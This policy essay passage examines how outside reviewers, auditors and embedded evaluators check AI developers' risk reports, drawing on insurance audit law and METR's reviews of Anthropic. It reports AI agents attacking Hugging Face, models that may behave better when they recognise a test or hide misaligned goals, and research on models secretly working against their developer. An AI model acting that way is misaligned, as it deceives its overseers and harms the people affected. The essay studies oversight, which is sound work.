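Even a skilled and powerful regulator may do nothing. US bank regulators became more active once they had to publish their orders, which suggests that it matters whether outsiders can see what a regulator does. California could make its regulator's work easier to see without publishing any confidential summaries. Its emergency office could report each year how many summaries it received, how many a specialist read and how often it asked the developer a question. If the last two numbers were zero, the Legislature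 would know that confidential reporting was not working.

Regulators can also lose their legal powers. President Trump's 2025 executive order aimed to block state AI safety laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If California lost its powers, the confidential summaries would remain in the emergency office's files, where neither the public nor another regulator could easily use them. Anyone who had saved a published report could still compare it with what the developer did next.

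## Independent review of what is not published

A developer can show its full risk report to an outside expert who publishes a judgement on it, so the public learns something about the unpublished material. The expert may also have skills that a thinly staffed regulator lacks.

Anyone with the underlying data can recalculate a figure, and a reviewer who has read a redacted passage can say whether the stated reason for removing it is true. It is much harder to confirm that a conclusion follows from the evidence, for example that a model's risk is "very low". EU insurance law requires outside confirmation only for figures.

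### The insurer's auditor

From January 2027, the new Article 51a of the European Union's Solvency II Directive will require insurers to have the balance sheet in their SFCR audited. Small and non-complex insurers and captives are exempt, but a country can remove the exemption or extend the audit to other parts of the SFCR. The auditor describes the audit and its results in a separate report. The insurer must send this report to the supervisor, but Article 51a does not require the insurer to publish it.

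For the coastal insurer in the earlier example, the auditor would check the assets and liabilities behind its €150 million of own funds, including what it expects to recover from its reinsurers. The auditor would not have to check the managers' guess that the two reinsurers might fail together, or their €160 million estimate, because both are in the ORSA report. A country could not use Article 51a to require this check, since the article covers only the SFCR. Unless the insurer hires a reviewer, the supervisor is the only outsider who checks the ORSA.

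Under Article 72, auditors must also promptly tell the supervisor about anything they discover in their work that is liable to cause serious problems, such as a breach of the capital requirements. The insurer cannot stop them, so an audit can protect policyholders who never read the result.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report covered the 2025 pilot report on sabotage. METR (2025) read the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic and METR both revised their documents several times, which probably improved them but made it harder for readers to see what the review had changed. In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews, one of the report it first received and one of the revised version.

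METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, assesses each of the report's five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security to the label. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but that some of the information in one passage could have been published with little downside. METR did not consider whether the report should have included other information that Anthropic had shared with it privately.

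METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But of the 15 claims it rated, it found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven. It had two main objections:

- A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and Anthropic had not analysed this closely enough. METR was therefore uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.
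- Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, five of them had first given a more positive answer and changed it after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

The second objection relied on a published document, so any careful reader could have raised it. Elsewhere, private information changed METR's mind. Anthropic told METR that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

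In May, METR was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's record since release. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. A reader told only that METR agreed would have missed this, so a review should include its reasons as well as its verdict.

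Reviewers also cannot vouch for what they have not examined. METR reviewed what Anthropic wrote in February about sabotage and automated research, so its agreement gave readers no information about the biological-weapons filters that were off for contractors at the time.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders investigate at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote their own account of the agents' behaviour instead of reviewing OpenAI's. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI.

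The reviewers depended on OpenAI for their data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. They then took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other reviewers could use similar checks to find out whether a company has given them a misleading selection.

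The investigators also could not test the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They did not have time to read all the transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat, so the public got an independent account of what the agents did but not of why OpenAI failed to stop them. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to cover the causes of misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

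### What the laws require

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and auditors will most easily be able to check whether a developer followed its own framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's evidence, which outside critics could not see, on whether the model had long-range autonomy. But a developer could pass such an audit every year by following a weak framework.

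Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. That would give developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, through which people could report an auditor's misconduct, but a register would not by itself require any developer to be audited.

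Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to a suitable reference model or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or to justify not using any evaluators. The AI Office, not the evaluators, is responsible for judging whether the developer's overall conclusion follows and whether its public summary is fair.

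### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). It encouraged employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. METR was then the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. In the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

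OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will spend four months, with a team of six, studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
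- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it fulfils the White House accord. thezvi welcomes the work but thinks it falls well short of the September pledge, because the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This criticism seems fair, since outsiders cannot easily check those commitments from published documents.

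Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

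Even with full access, a small team will miss things. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Suppose the team can examine a random 5% of a company's safety decisions. If 40 of the company's safety decisions are seriously flawed, the team has about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only one is flawed, the chance is 5%. Six people could therefore discover that a company is generally careless but easily miss a single mistake that could lead to a catastrophe.

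### Who pays the reviewer

Insurers pay their own auditors, and Anthropic pays Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Suppose a reviewer earns $2 million from a review and $50 million from other work with the same developer. If a harsh review had a 10% chance of ending the other work, it would cost the reviewer an expected $5 million, more than the fee for the review.

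METR avoids this problem by refusing payment, though it accepts free use of the models. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth during their six days. But METR still needs developers to give it access. The investigators admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

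The law could reduce both kinds of dependence. If developers had to admit a reviewer every year, as Illinois will require, a harsh reviewer would not have to fear that the developer would end reviews altogether, though it might choose someone else. A public body could prevent that by appointing the reviewers itself and charging developers for them.

### Who controls publication

The terms of publication vary widely:

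| Review | What the developer can keep out of the published version |
|---|---|
| METR on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Sensitive information; it could also veto the whole review |
| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI, August 2026 | Any non-public information, beyond the scope and terms of the work |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
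| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

A veto can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. If developers veto the three unfavourable reviews out of ten, the public sees only the seven favourable ones. Anthropic did not use its veto in March, and the only change it obtained was vaguer wording on one minor point. It had also let METR announce that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. Anthropic has since given up the right to block METR's assessments.

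Reviewers can also disclose how much a redaction matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its findings. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

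These terms deal with what the public learns, but if a reviewer finds an urgent danger, it matters more that someone with the power to act hears about it. AI laws could copy Article 72 and require reviewers to warn the regulator whatever their confidentiality agreement says. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees, so they might not protect a METR researcher working in Anthropic's offices.

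### No agreed standard for "very low"

Solvency II has detailed rules for valuing assets and liabilities, so two auditors with the same contracts should arrive at similar figures. AI reviewers have no such rules for judging the risk of catastrophe. If one thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year and another thinks 1 in 100,000, both might still agree that the risk is "very low".

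The tests behind the judgement are also unreliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says that results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, thinks the tests are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

One answer is to split the judgement into claims that someone can check. METR criticised the Opus 4.6 report for making few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. If a developer predicted that its model would fail at least 90% of a set of week-long tasks, an auditor could run the tasks and count the failures. The auditor would still have to judge whether those failures meant the model was safe, but readers could tell which conclusions had been tested and which relied on judgement.

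### Trusting an opinion without seeing its grounds

A reviewer's agreement is worth something only if the reviewer would probably have objected to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that 20% of developers' "low risk" verdicts are wrong, and that a reviewer mistakenly disputes 5% of the correct ones. The value of the reviewer's agreement then depends on how many wrong verdicts the reviewer catches:

| Wrong verdicts the reviewer catches | Chance that a verdict is wrong after the reviewer agrees with it |
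|---|---|
| 60% | About 10% |
| 10% | About 19% |

Readers learn little from the weaker reviewer's work, and they cannot easily tell which reviewer they have. An insurer's failure may expose its auditor's mistakes, but nobody can build up a similar record from AI catastrophes. A regulator could test reviewers by giving them risk reports with deliberate errors and publishing how many of the errors each one finds.

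As a reviewer, METR has disputed evidence even when it agreed with the verdict, and it tries to mark where its opinion depends on unpublished material. In the Opus 4.6 review, the redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, so readers could check most of its grounds themselves.

Published recommendations also help, because readers can check later whether the company followed them. In March METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% of use to nearly all use. In August the company disclosed that its monitoring still did not cover all use of its AI agents.

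Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, in which the company redacted an entire incident. The trust had not done so when thezvi wrote about the report, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own model for an opinion on the redaction.
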